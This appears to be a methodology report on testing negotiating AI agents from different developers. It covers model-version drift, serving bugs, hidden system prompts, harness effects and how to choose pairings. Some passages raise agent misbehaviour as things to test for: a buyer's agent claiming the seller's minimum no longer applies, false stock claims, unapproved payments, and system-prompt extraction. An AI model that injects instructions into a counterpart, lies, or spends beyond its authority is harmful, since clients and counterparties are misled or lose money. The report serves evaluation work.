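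In simulations with ten answers per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models that hide a watermark in their text, meaning it detected a typical change of this kind about three times in four. It was much weaker against the mildest quantization. It detected every substitution of one model for another, except for some between close relatives in Meta's Llama family.

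Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes these models' parameters, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with a genuine copy. Eleven endpoints differed from it, including all of Perplexity's, and some differed as much as a different model would have. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that no audited company saw the results before publication. Each audit cost less than $1.

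Outsiders have no genuine copy of GPT or Claude, so a tester can only compare a closed model's outputs with its earlier ones. Consistent outputs would not prove that the endpoint served the right model to begin with. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official APIs with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave detectably different answers to mathematics and science questions than the official APIs did. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the sampled prompts. A researcher in a country that OpenAI doesn't serve may be tempted to use a shadow API, but could not justify attributing the results to GPT.

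A statistical difference also may not matter for the task. An endpoint's wording might change while its bargaining stays the same. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between *d* and differences in accuracy on a programming test.

### How often endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues used a cheaper method to look for changes over time. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded these values. The values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because its servers also handle other users' requests, so the researchers compared averages. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training in small open models that the researchers had altered themselves. Hourly monitoring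 would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which may surprise users who expect a published model to stay the same. A copy rented from a host is less stable than one on the tester's own machines. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. This is reassuring about OpenAI's snapshots, but if changes occur at random, a true rate of about 0.4 per endpoint per year would still produce no changes one time in 20.

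The suspected changes remain unconfirmed. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts, declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed small changes. Their sample contains no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned the values the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) seeks a cheap way for customers without special access to detect changes, which would suit a test across developers better.

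Suppose, as a pessimistic assumption, that each endpoint changes at random times, independently of the others, and once every 60 days on average. The expected number of changes in a 30-day test with two endpoints is then 2 × 30/60 = 1, and the probability of no changes is e⁻¹, or about 37%. With four endpoints, the expected number is two and the probability of none is e⁻², or about 14%.

| Endpoints in a 30-day test | Chance of no change at one per 60 days (assumed) | Chance of no change at 0.86 per year (Chauvin and colleagues) |
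|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 87% |
| 4 | 14% | 75% |
| 24 | Less than 0.01% | 18% |

The assumed rate is about seven times the measured one, so a careful tester with two pinned endpoints will probably see no change in a month. A tester using all 24 models from the laptop example should still expect at least one change at the measured rate. Changes to different models are also unlikely to be independent, since a developer that replaces its serving software may alter all three of its models on the same day.

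### The Claude bugs of 2025

A model's behavior can also change by accident. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case, in which three bugs in Anthropic's serving stack lowered the quality of Claude's answers between early August and mid-September 2025. Pinning a version did not protect customers, because the model itself had not changed.

The longest-running bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse, and it peaked two days later at 16%. On Amazon's Bedrock the figure never exceeded 0.18%, so two people testing the same model through different services could have had quite different experiences.

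A faulty setting on 25 August also made some Claude models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. Another change that week exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The fault sometimes excluded the most probable next token from the model's options. Engineers struggled to reproduce it because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

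The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. In a negotiation where Claude writes 20 messages, if each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, about 15% of runs would contain at least one misrouted message. With perfectly sticky routing, only 0.8% of runs would be affected, but Claude would be impaired in all 20 messages. The tester might mistake these runs for rare failures of judgment.

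Anthropic says its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status page for the incident, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes, and Anthropic published the full account on 17 September. A tester who ran Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 3 September would have finished two weeks before then.

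Anthropic also says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its unusually detailed account should not count against it in a comparison with companies that publish nothing. The case does show that before-and-after tests can miss rare faults. At a rate of 0.8%, a check with 250 answers would contain about two faulty ones, too few for Gao and colleagues' method to detect.

### A practical protocol

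The tester should pin a snapshot if the developer offers one, and use an alias only if not. The tester should note the snapshot's retirement date before starting. Open-weight models should run on the tester's own machines, from a saved copy of the parameters.

For every request, the software should log the time, the model name requested, the model name returned, the settings, the host and any other identifier in the response. It should also record refusals and sudden changes in response speed or length, which may be the only visible signs of a fallback model. These logs let testers find the affected runs when a developer later announces a fault, though they can't prove that nothing changed.

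Each endpoint also needs a fixed set of check prompts that the tester repeats throughout the test, perhaps daily. Wikipedia fragments detect a general change, but offers from the negotiation itself are more relevant. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for outcomes that fall into a few categories:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the earlier and later versions' outcomes for the same prompt x. The tester might present 100 fixed offers for the laptops and record whether the agent accepts, rejects, makes a counteroffer or refuses to continue. If 12 outcomes differ when the tester repeats the set a week later, D is 0.12. Because the model's answers vary even without an update, the tester should run the set twice on the first day to measure D when the model has not changed. *RADE* also notes that D misses changes within a category, such as a lower counteroffer, so the tester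 should record prices too. It recommends using a second set of new prompts alongside the fixed one.

Checking 24 endpoints for changes at the 5% significance level would produce at least one false alarm about 71% of the time even if none had changed. Dividing the threshold by 24, to about 0.2%, keeps the overall risk near 5%, and a tester who checks daily has to be stricter. Testers should follow up an alarm with a larger check before discarding any data.

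In addition to the checks, the tester should run a few negotiations from every pairing each day, in random order. If all the GPT-Claude negotiations take place in the first week and all the GPT-Gemini ones in the fourth, a change in GPT between those weeks will look like a difference between Claude and Gemini. When the pairings are mixed, a change on day 20 affects all of GPT's pairings at once, and the tester can analyse the days before and after it separately. Mixing them doesn't add to the cost, although rate limits may lengthen the schedule.

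At the end, the tester should repeat a sample of the earliest runs. This shows whether a change affected the negotiations themselves, but it takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose two agents cooperate in 80% of runs at the start, where "cooperate" means that they reach a deal within both clients' limits. To detect a fall to 70% with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs needed in each period is roughly

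n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The tester therefore needs about 290 runs before the change and 290 after it for each pairing of configurations. With only 30 runs in each period, cooperation would have to fall from 80% to about 47% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the drop. Few testers can afford 290 repeats of every pairing, so it makes sense to monitor all endpoints with cheap check prompts and reserve the full set of repeats for a few important pairings.

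### Which agent changed?

When a test involves only one model, a change in the results suggests that the model has changed. In a negotiation, each agent responds to what the other writes, so an update to one alters the behaviour of both. Suppose an update makes GPT open with much lower offers for the laptops, and Claude, which has not changed, then ends more negotiations without a deal. Someone reading the transcripts might well conclude that Anthropic had updated Claude.

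*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, treats changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update and advises testers to isolate each variable first. The same approach works for two agents. The check prompts test each endpoint without a live partner, so if GPT fails its check and Claude passes, that suggests GPT is the one that changed. Testers can also compare other pairings. If GPT has changed, its negotiations with Gemini and Grok should shift as well, while those between Claude and Gemini should not.

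The tester can also replay part of an old negotiation. It gives Claude the first ten messages of a run from day 1, asks for the next message several times, and compares the answers with replies collected at the same point on day 1. Both sets follow the same history, so a difference has to come from Claude's side. As another precaution, the tester can run an open-weight model on its own machines as a negotiating partner. If GPT's results against this unchanging partner shift, GPT or the services around it must have changed.

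These methods work less well when both agents change. Two updates can cancel each other out, for instance if GPT becomes more demanding and Claude more generous, leaving the number of deals the same. If both old versions are still available, the tester can run each version of one agent against each version of the other. Once either developer retires its old version, some of those combinations can no longer be run.

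### Frozen versions and the agents people use

Results from a pinned model version may describe an agent that hardly anyone still uses. People who negotiate through a chatbot get whichever version its developer is running that day. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, seven developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

The objection is weaker for companies that build agents on an API, because they can pin versions themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends a similar practice, in which automatic checks compare each update with the company's safety and performance standards and block it until someone has reviewed any failure. A retailer that follows this advice may keep its sales agent on an older snapshot for months. Consumers' agents are more likely to follow the latest release, so a realistic test may well pair an agent on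 a fixed version with one whose version changes.

Testers need frozen model versions to explain why one pairing does better than another, because otherwise an update between runs might account for the difference. They also need current versions to check whether the finding still applies. A sensible approach is to run most tests on snapshots and a smaller share on the matching aliases, which point to the current versions, interleaving the two on the same days. When their results begin to differ, the tester knows that the published result is going out of date and can report when this began.

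## Dealing with unknown system prompts and product software

A tester who has pinned a snapshot of Claude knows which model is selling the laptops. But the shop also adds instructions, tools, memory and filters, and outsiders can see very little of them. The tester has to choose substitutes, and that choice can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

### What surrounds the model

A chatbot's developer surrounds its model with similar parts, but a shop's instructions are specific to its business. A laptop seller's instructions might include its lowest acceptable price, its discounts for large orders and when a human has to approve the deal.

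*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) says models are supposed to rank the developer's basic rules first, then the deploying company's instructions, then the user's messages, and finally whatever the model reads through its tools. This order doesn't fit a negotiation between agents well, because the other agent is neither the user nor a tool. If the tester's harness presents the buyer's offers as user messages, the seller's model should give them more weight than if they arrive as text from a tool. That could affect how the seller's model responds when the buyer's agent writes that the seller's minimum price no longer applies. The tester should present both agents' messages in the same way and report which way was used.

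In many business products, no single company knows every part of the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. One was HubSpot's Breeze, where a business fills in the blanks of a prompt template and the software selects an OpenAI model. HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agent, and the business can't inspect the model. Nine of the 13 business platforms in the index let customers choose among models, so the other party to a negotiation may not know which developer's model it is dealing with.

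Developers may add their own instructions even when a model is used through an API. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, notes that xAI publishes text that it inserts before other instructions when it serves Grok through its API. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that GPT-5 could give the current date through the API, even when he supplied a system prompt that didn't mention it. He inferred that OpenAI was adding hidden instructions. "The bare model" therefore means the model with as few additions as the developer allows.

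### What developers publish

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. According to its documentation page *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search. The Future of Life Institute cites Willison's finding from May 2025 that the published text left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. A buyer's agent that compares laptop prices online would need both search and tools, so its prompt would differ somewhat from the published one.

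Anthropic's updates to the published system prompts for the Claude app do not apply to its API. The prompts can therefore help a tester simulate a consumer using the app to haggle over a laptop, but they give no information about a shop's sales agent built on the same model.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no system prompts for their leading systems as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Whoever hosts a model with public parameters chooses its system prompt, but an earlier edition of the institute's comparison found that Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose the prompts for their own hosted services.

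OpenAI is more open about its coding agent, Codex, and publishes the harness. In April 2026, Willison quoted a line from the Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 that forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins and raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI presumably added it to suppress that model's habit of mentioning them. A tester who left out these instructions might record a fault that Codex customers rarely see.

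Accounts conflict on whether xAI publishes its system prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited it with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products on GitHub, but in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat systems. xAI's record had gaps before then. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt containing a sentence that Willison could not find in the published history, and he criticized the company for updating that history by hand. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, praises Anthropic for publishing its prompts and lists no progress of any kind for xAI. A published prompt is only the developer's claim about what it runs, and testers should record its date.

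Prompts can also change much faster than models. Neumann and colleagues reproduce edits to a Grok prompt from 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. xAI removed a line encouraging politically incorrect claims, restored a similar one three days later, and then added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of xAI or Elon Musk. A tester negotiating with the product that week would have dealt with several versions of the agent, even if the model never changed.

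Agents for business and web browsing are mostly closed. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of their 30 agents were fully closed, while seven, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had an open framework or harness. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on capabilities and safety) that covered the agent as well as its model. Their index's sample entry, for Claude Code, covers tools, memory, approvals and safety tests but has no field for the system prompt. Adding one would be an easy way to show testers which instructions are public and when they last changed.

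### How much the harness can matter

The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

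The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% with reasoning at maximum, and from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning turned off. Across reasoning settings, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. A tester's conclusion about how much the reasoning setting matters would therefore depend on which harness they used.

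OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also suggest this effect.

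Differences in harness can easily distort comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The outlet admits making this mistake in its own launch coverage. A test between rival developers' agents risks the same error if one agent runs in its developer's preferred harness and the other in a generic one. Testers can use a shared harness to compare the models under equal conditions, or each developer's own harness to compare something closer to the products people buy. Either choice is reasonable if testers state which one they made.

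In the laptop negotiation, 40 short messages would fit easily into a model's memory, so compaction would make little difference. Discarding the private reasoning could matter more, because a seller's agent that had planned to hold its price until message 30 would have to work out a new plan before each reply, using only the visible offers.

However, ARC-AGI-3 has no opponent, and both comparisons changed the software without showing what a change of instructions would do, so they can't show how much a prompt affects a negotiated price. The Grok episode suggests that prompts can change behavior substantially, but it had no control group, and the model may also have mattered. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a similar edit would have changed the behavior of other companies' models as much. To find out how much the prompt matters in the laptop negotiation, the tester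 has to vary it and measure the effect.

### Four ways to test without knowing the prompt

| Option | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model with the tester's prompt | How the model responds to instructions the tester controls | How any real product behaves |
| The model with the developer's published prompt | How much that prompt changes the model's behavior | The effect of unpublished prompts, tools and filters |
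| The finished product, tested from outside | What a customer would experience that day | Which part of the product caused it |
| The real prompt, disclosed in confidence | Which instruction causes a behavior | Whether other researchers would get the same result, since they can't see the prompt |

The bare model is the best choice for comparing developers because the tester can give every model the same instructions. But the tester has to guess what a real shop's prompt contains, and may leave out its approval rules or sales targets.

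Published system prompts are more useful for testing the buyer's agent, because consumers are more likely to use a chat app without customizing it. The tester can give Claude the system prompt Anthropic publishes and then ask it to buy laptops as a consumer would. If Claude behaves differently when only the prompt is removed, the prompt is the likely cause.

To test finished products, a tester can build a mock laptop shop, connect a sales agent to it and send several companies' consumer agents there to buy. This avoids placing false orders with real shops and includes product controls that an API test leaves out. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent asks its user to approve a checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser carries on by itself once it has started. The tester has to decide in advance how the human will respond to approval requests, because approving everything would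 produce different results from reading each order carefully.

Combining several of these options can help locate the cause of a result. Suppose a buyer's agent exceeds its budget in 6% of runs with the tester's prompt, 5% with the published prompt and 1% in the finished app. Something unpublished in the app probably prevents most of the overspending. It might be an approval step, a filter, another prompt or a different version of the model, and only the developer can say which.

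If a developer discloses its system prompt in confidence, the tester can remove one instruction at a time and see how the agent's behavior changes. The developer may forbid the tester to publish the prompt, in which case readers have to trust the tester's account of it. A neutral host could make this access easier to arrange.

A fifth option, extracting the hidden prompt from the product, produces poor evidence. The extracted text may be incomplete, out of date or invented, and outsiders have no original to compare it with. In July 2025, Willison discussed a report that Grok 4 Heavy would not reveal its prompt. He later added that the apparent refusal might be a display fault, and that any text it did show might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search. He could not tell which explanation was right. Even a perfect copy would omit the filters and approval steps around the model.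 The attempt may also breach the developer's ban on reverse engineering, and the tester could lose the account that the rest of the study depends on.

### Three prompts for one seller

Suppose the tester knows that a shop's agent sells laptops but not what instructions the shop gave it. The tester can write several plausible prompts and see how much the results depend on which one the agent gets. Each prompt states that the shop has 200 laptops, that the list price is $1,000 each and that the agent must not accept less than $850, so the prompts differ only in their final instructions.

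- Cautious: "State only what the stock file confirms. Refer any doubtful question to a colleague."
- Neutral: "Look for terms that suit both sides."
- Hard: "Get the highest price you can. Concede slowly and give nothing away for free."

The buyer's agent has a limit of $950 and keeps the same model and prompt throughout. The tester pairs it with two seller models, A and B, until each combination of seller model and prompt has produced 25 deals. These are invented average prices:

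| Seller's model | Cautious | Neutral | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $880 | $900 | $935 | $905 |
| B | $890 | $915 | $925 | $910 |

A sold for $880 to $935 depending on the prompt, and B for $890 to $925. A got the higher price under the hard prompt. Reporting these ranges is more useful than reporting only the last column, which would suggest that B is a slightly better seller. The ranges cover only the prompts tried, and a real shop's instructions could produce a result outside them.

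Prices alone can also mislead because they leave out negotiations that ended without a deal. Suppose A reaches a deal in 95% of runs with the neutral prompt but only 55% with the hard one. Counting failed runs as zero, its average gain over the $850 minimum is 0.95 × $50 = $47.50 per laptop with the neutral prompt and 0.55 × $85 = $46.75 with the hard one, so hard bargaining raises the price without making the shop better off.

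For safety failures, the tester should report the failure rate under the worst prompt as well as the average. If the seller's agent makes false claims about stock in 1%, 2% and 9% of runs under the three prompts, the simple average is 4%. But nobody knows how common each kind of prompt is among real shops. If 80% of shops used something like the worst prompt and the rest were split evenly between the other two, the average would be 7.5%.

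### Separating the prompt from the model

Running every seller model with every prompt lets the tester split each average price into four parts:

y = μ + a + b + c

Here μ is the overall average, a is the effect of the model, b is the effect of the prompt, and c is whatever remains for that particular combination. The overall average in the table is $907.50. Model A's average is $2.50 below it, and the hard prompt's average is $22.50 above it. For model A with the hard prompt, this gives

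935 = 907.5 − 2.5 + 22.5 + 7.5

The final $7.50 means that A responds more strongly to the hard prompt than the two separate effects would predict. Measured by squared deviations summed over all six combinations, about 90% of the variation comes from the prompt, 2% from the model and 8% from the way the two combine. If the tester had given A the hard prompt and B the cautious one, the $45 difference between them would have looked like a difference between developers.

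Some of this variation may be chance. If individual prices have a standard deviation of $20 and the deals are independent, each average has a standard error of 20/√25 = $4. Averaged over both models, the hard and cautious prompts differ by $45 with a standard error of $4, so that difference is very unlikely to be chance. The models differ by $5 with a standard error of about $3.30, which could well be chance. Switching from cautious to hard raises A's price by $20 more than it raises B's, with a standard error of $8. This is fairly good evidence that the models respond differently to the same instructions.

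A single phrase might also produce the effect. The tester can check this by rewording each prompt several times while keeping its meaning. If results vary as much among versions of the hard prompt as between the hard and neutral prompts, then whether a prompt is hard or neutral explains very little of the variation. The tester can also treat the harness as a factor and test each harness with every combination of model and prompt.

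### Secrecy and the tester's need to know

Neumann and colleagues write that developers keep system prompts private to guard against prompt injection, to protect proprietary methods, and because they fear that users who can read the safety rules will find ways around them. When Anthropic began publishing its prompts, some in the industry warned that criminals might benefit, although ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* judged that the threat had not grown significantly. Anthropic has continued to publish at least part of its prompts, which suggests it finds the risk tolerable for general chat instructions. A list of the exact conditions that trigger a fraud check would be more sensitive.

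The trade-secret argument is stronger for small companies than for model developers. A start-up whose product runs on other companies' models may have little to protect except its prompts and harness, and a rival could copy a good prompt in minutes.

In a negotiation, the strongest reason to keep a system prompt private is client confidentiality. A buyer who learned that a shop would accept $850 per laptop could refuse to pay more. If the buyer had been willing to pay up to $950 each for 200 laptops, knowing the shop's minimum could save the buyer up to $20,000. Shops should not have to reveal their minimum price for a study.

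But a tester rarely needs the real figure. The shop could disclose its instructions with the prices and customers' names left blank, and the tester could invent them. Products like Breeze already use templates with blanks, so their makers could share the template without exposing any client. The tester would still need to know which tools the agent has, when it asks for human approval and when the instructions last changed. For the most sensitive security rules, the company could run the test itself and report the effect of turning them off.

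Regulators may eventually see more than testers do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, commits its signatories to include the system prompt in each model's Model Report. The code applies to companies that develop models, so a shop's instructions to its sales agent would not appear in those reports.

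## Choosing which pairings to test

The laptop negotiation has 144 configurations, 18 from each of the eight developers, and the tester has to choose which to pair. Most pairings will go untested. This matters more if agents from different developers behave together in ways the tester couldn't predict from each agent's other negotiations.

### Counting the pairings

There are n(n − 1)/2 different pairs among n configurations, so eight developers with 18 configurations each (144 in total) produce 10,296 pairs. Of these, 1,224 join two configurations from the same developer (8 × 18 × 17/2), which leaves 9,072 cross-developer pairings.

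These figures count each pairing once, regardless of which agent buys and which sells. Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of seller's model affected the outcome much more than the choice of buyer's model, so Claude selling to GPT is a different test from GPT selling to Claude. Testing both role assignments doubles the count from 9,072 to 18,144. If the tester also pairs configurations with copies of themselves and with others from the same developer, the total is n², or 20,736.

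The count rises quickly as the market grows. A ninth developer with 18 configurations would add 18 × 144 = 2,592 pairings before roles. Larger groups are worse. The number of groups of k agents, with copies allowed, is

C(n + k − 1, k) = (n + k − 1)! / (k! (n − 1)!)

Eight agents, one from each developer, can form 36 groups of two but 330 groups of four. All 144 configurations can form about 18.7 million groups of four.

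### How many runs each pairing needs

Suppose that a pairing goes badly wrong in 1% of runs, for instance because the buyer's agent pays a deposit that its client never approved. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them contain no such failure is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 runs. For 9,072 pairings, that comes to about 2.7 million runs, or 5.4 million with both role assignments. And 299 clean runs would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. A failure that happens once in 10,000 negotiations would almost certainly escape, although a market with a million negotiations a year would see about 100 of them.

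The total is this large because the tester wants a separate guarantee for every pairing. Testing each pairing once would take 9,072 runs. If none failed, the tester could be 95% confident that the average failure rate across all pairings was below about 0.03%, but a pairing that fails half the time would have an even chance of passing its only run. The same number of runs could instead test 30 pairings 299 times each and leave the other 9,042 untested. The better plan depends on how much pairings differ from one another.

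### Whether mixed pairings need tests of their own

Experiments so far give good reasons to doubt that agents behave the same way with every partner, though fewer than one might expect directly compare same-model and mixed-model play. If agents did behave the same way, each developer could just pair its agent with a copy of itself and publish the result.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, put 12 copies of one model in a donation game. In each round, a donor decides how much of its resources to give to a partner, who receives double that amount. After each generation of 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and new agents see the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, GPT-4o groups became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups showed little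 reliable increase.

Each model had only five runs, and Claude failed to build up cooperation in two of them. First-generation donations averaged 44% and 47% in those two runs, and between 50% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups whose donations start below some threshold end up mutually selfish. If they are right, a few less-generous agents from another developer could bring a Claude group's average below that threshold. They did not test mixed groups, which they list as a limitation.

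When agents could pay to punish each other, Gemini did so in 14.29% of encounters and Claude in 0.06%. Testing Claude only with copies of itself therefore shows almost nothing about how it reacts to punishment, which it would face regularly in a group that included Gemini.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested language models from different developers against each other and against simple programmed strategies. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The language models made 31,949 moves in total.

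In one tournament, every match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, which left little time to retaliate. GPT-4o-mini still cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2%. Successful agents multiplied between phases, and Gemini went from 2 of the 24 places to 16 while GPT disappeared. Testing GPT-4o-mini only against itself would have missed this weakness, because two copies would have looked like ideal partners. A scripted opponent that always defects would have revealed it, however, so this result supports testing with varied partners more than testing with rival developers' agents.

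Another tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the programmed strategies. Gemini's cooperation rate was 92.5%, compared with 85.2% in an earlier tournament with the same 10% chance of ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros think Gemini recognized more capable opponents and adapted. But Gemini may simply have followed much the same rule with partners who gave it fewer reasons to retaliate, since after a round of mutual cooperation it cooperated again 99.2% of the time in both tournaments. Each tournament ran only once, and the results don't separate same-model matches from mixed ones.

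*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the widest direct comparison. In its main design, 16 mostly cheap models from seven developers played 38 games in all 120 possible pairings and with copies of themselves, with five trials planned per pairing and game. Most models cooperated with other models about as much as with their own copies, or less. A developer that tests its agent only with copies of itself will therefore tend to overestimate how much it cooperates with other agents.

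That study lacks some of the data a tester would most want, because its nine frontier models cost 10 to 30 times more per trial and so played only against programmed strategies. Its trial counts also conflict. Affonso gives 54,560 trials for the 16-model design but 51,906 for the whole study, and the counts listed for those 16 models add up to 47,969, which suggests that some planned trials are missing.

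Negotiation experiments suggest the same. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models from the same family reached deals more often with each other than with other models, with GPT-4o-mini as the only exception. Liang and Xu compared how newer models divided the surplus, which is the gap between the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay ($100 per laptop in the running example). As a buyer, GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the surplus against a copy of itself but an average of 54.7% against Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. For each mixed pair of developers, all 480 negotiations ended in a deal, so a tester who looked only at deal rates would have found no difference between these pairings.

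Mixing did less harm in a purely cooperative task. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and win or lose as a team. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok player and one to four o4-mini players scored between those averages, a result the paper calls preliminary. Agents trained by older reinforcement-learning methods usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners.

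Agents can also differ when they run on the same model. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest for cooperative agents in which all 25 teams had to use Google's Gemma 2 model and could change only the harness. Five agents scored significantly higher than a standard baseline agent, and most of the others did no better or did worse. Agents from two companies that build on the same model may therefore need to be tested together, even though a count of cross-developer pairings leaves them out.

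Mixed pairings clearly produce different results, but it is less clear that the results are surprising, because many of the differences follow from how each agent reacts to what its partner does. These experiments measured points, prices and deals, so they give little evidence about false claims or unauthorized payments. This evidence doesn't justify skipping mixed pairings, but a tester can reasonably hope to learn about many of them by testing a few.

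### Reference panels

A reference panel is a fixed set of partners that every tested agent meets. This approach is well established for reinforcement learning agents. Melting Pot, a benchmark for such agents, separates the rules of a situation from the "background population" in it, so researchers can place a new agent among unfamiliar partners. Smith and colleagues adapted this method for language models. In "visitor" mode, one tested agent joins a majority of background agents, which shows whether it can adapt to them. In "resident" mode, copies of the tested agent form the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present.

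For the laptop test, the tester could proceed as follows.

1. Choose one configuration from each developer, such as its most popular model with the neutral prompt. These eight form the panel.
2. Pair each of the 144 configurations with the seven panel members from other developers, which gives 144 × 7 = 1,008 pairings.
3. Subtract the 28 pairings between panel members, which step 2 counts twice. This leaves 980.

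The panel cuts the work by 89% and makes results easy to compare, since every agent faces the same partners. But it leaves out any pairing without a panel member. If all eight members use the neutral prompt, a hard-bargaining Claude is never tested against a hard-bargaining GPT, although that pair may be the most likely to end in threats or false claims. Adding one hard bargainer per developer to the panel would help, but it would nearly double the number of pairings.

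Developers may also tune their agents to a panel they know. Several participants in the Concordia contest reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, where the organizers used partners the participants had not seen. A tester who repeats the laptop test every year should keep part of the panel secret and replace some members each time.

Panel members don't have to be language models. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents against six families of fixed counterparts. In the early rounds, the counterparts' average prices hardly depended on which agent they faced, so differences in the results came from the agents. On one measure of how they closed deals, 12 of the 13 agents scored higher as sellers than as buyers, which is another reason to test both roles. The weakness of fixed counterparts, like that of any scripted partner, is that they make no unplanned errors.

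### Covering designs

Software testers often can't try every combination of settings, so they use a covering design, a small set of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. This works well when one or two particular settings are enough to trigger most faults.

In the laptop test, each pairing has six variables: the buyer's model, reasoning setting and prompt, and the same three for the seller. Each of the 24 models can buy from the 21 that belong to other developers, so testing every buyer model with every eligible seller model takes at least 24 × 21 = 504 pairings. Those 504 are also enough to cover every other two-way combination, because each model buys 21 times and sells 21 times, which leaves ample room to rotate the settings and prompts. The tester therefore runs one in 36 of the 18,144 possible pairings.

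| Selection | Pairings | Runs at 299 each |
|---|---|---|
| All cross-developer pairings, both role assignments | 18,144 | 5.4 million |
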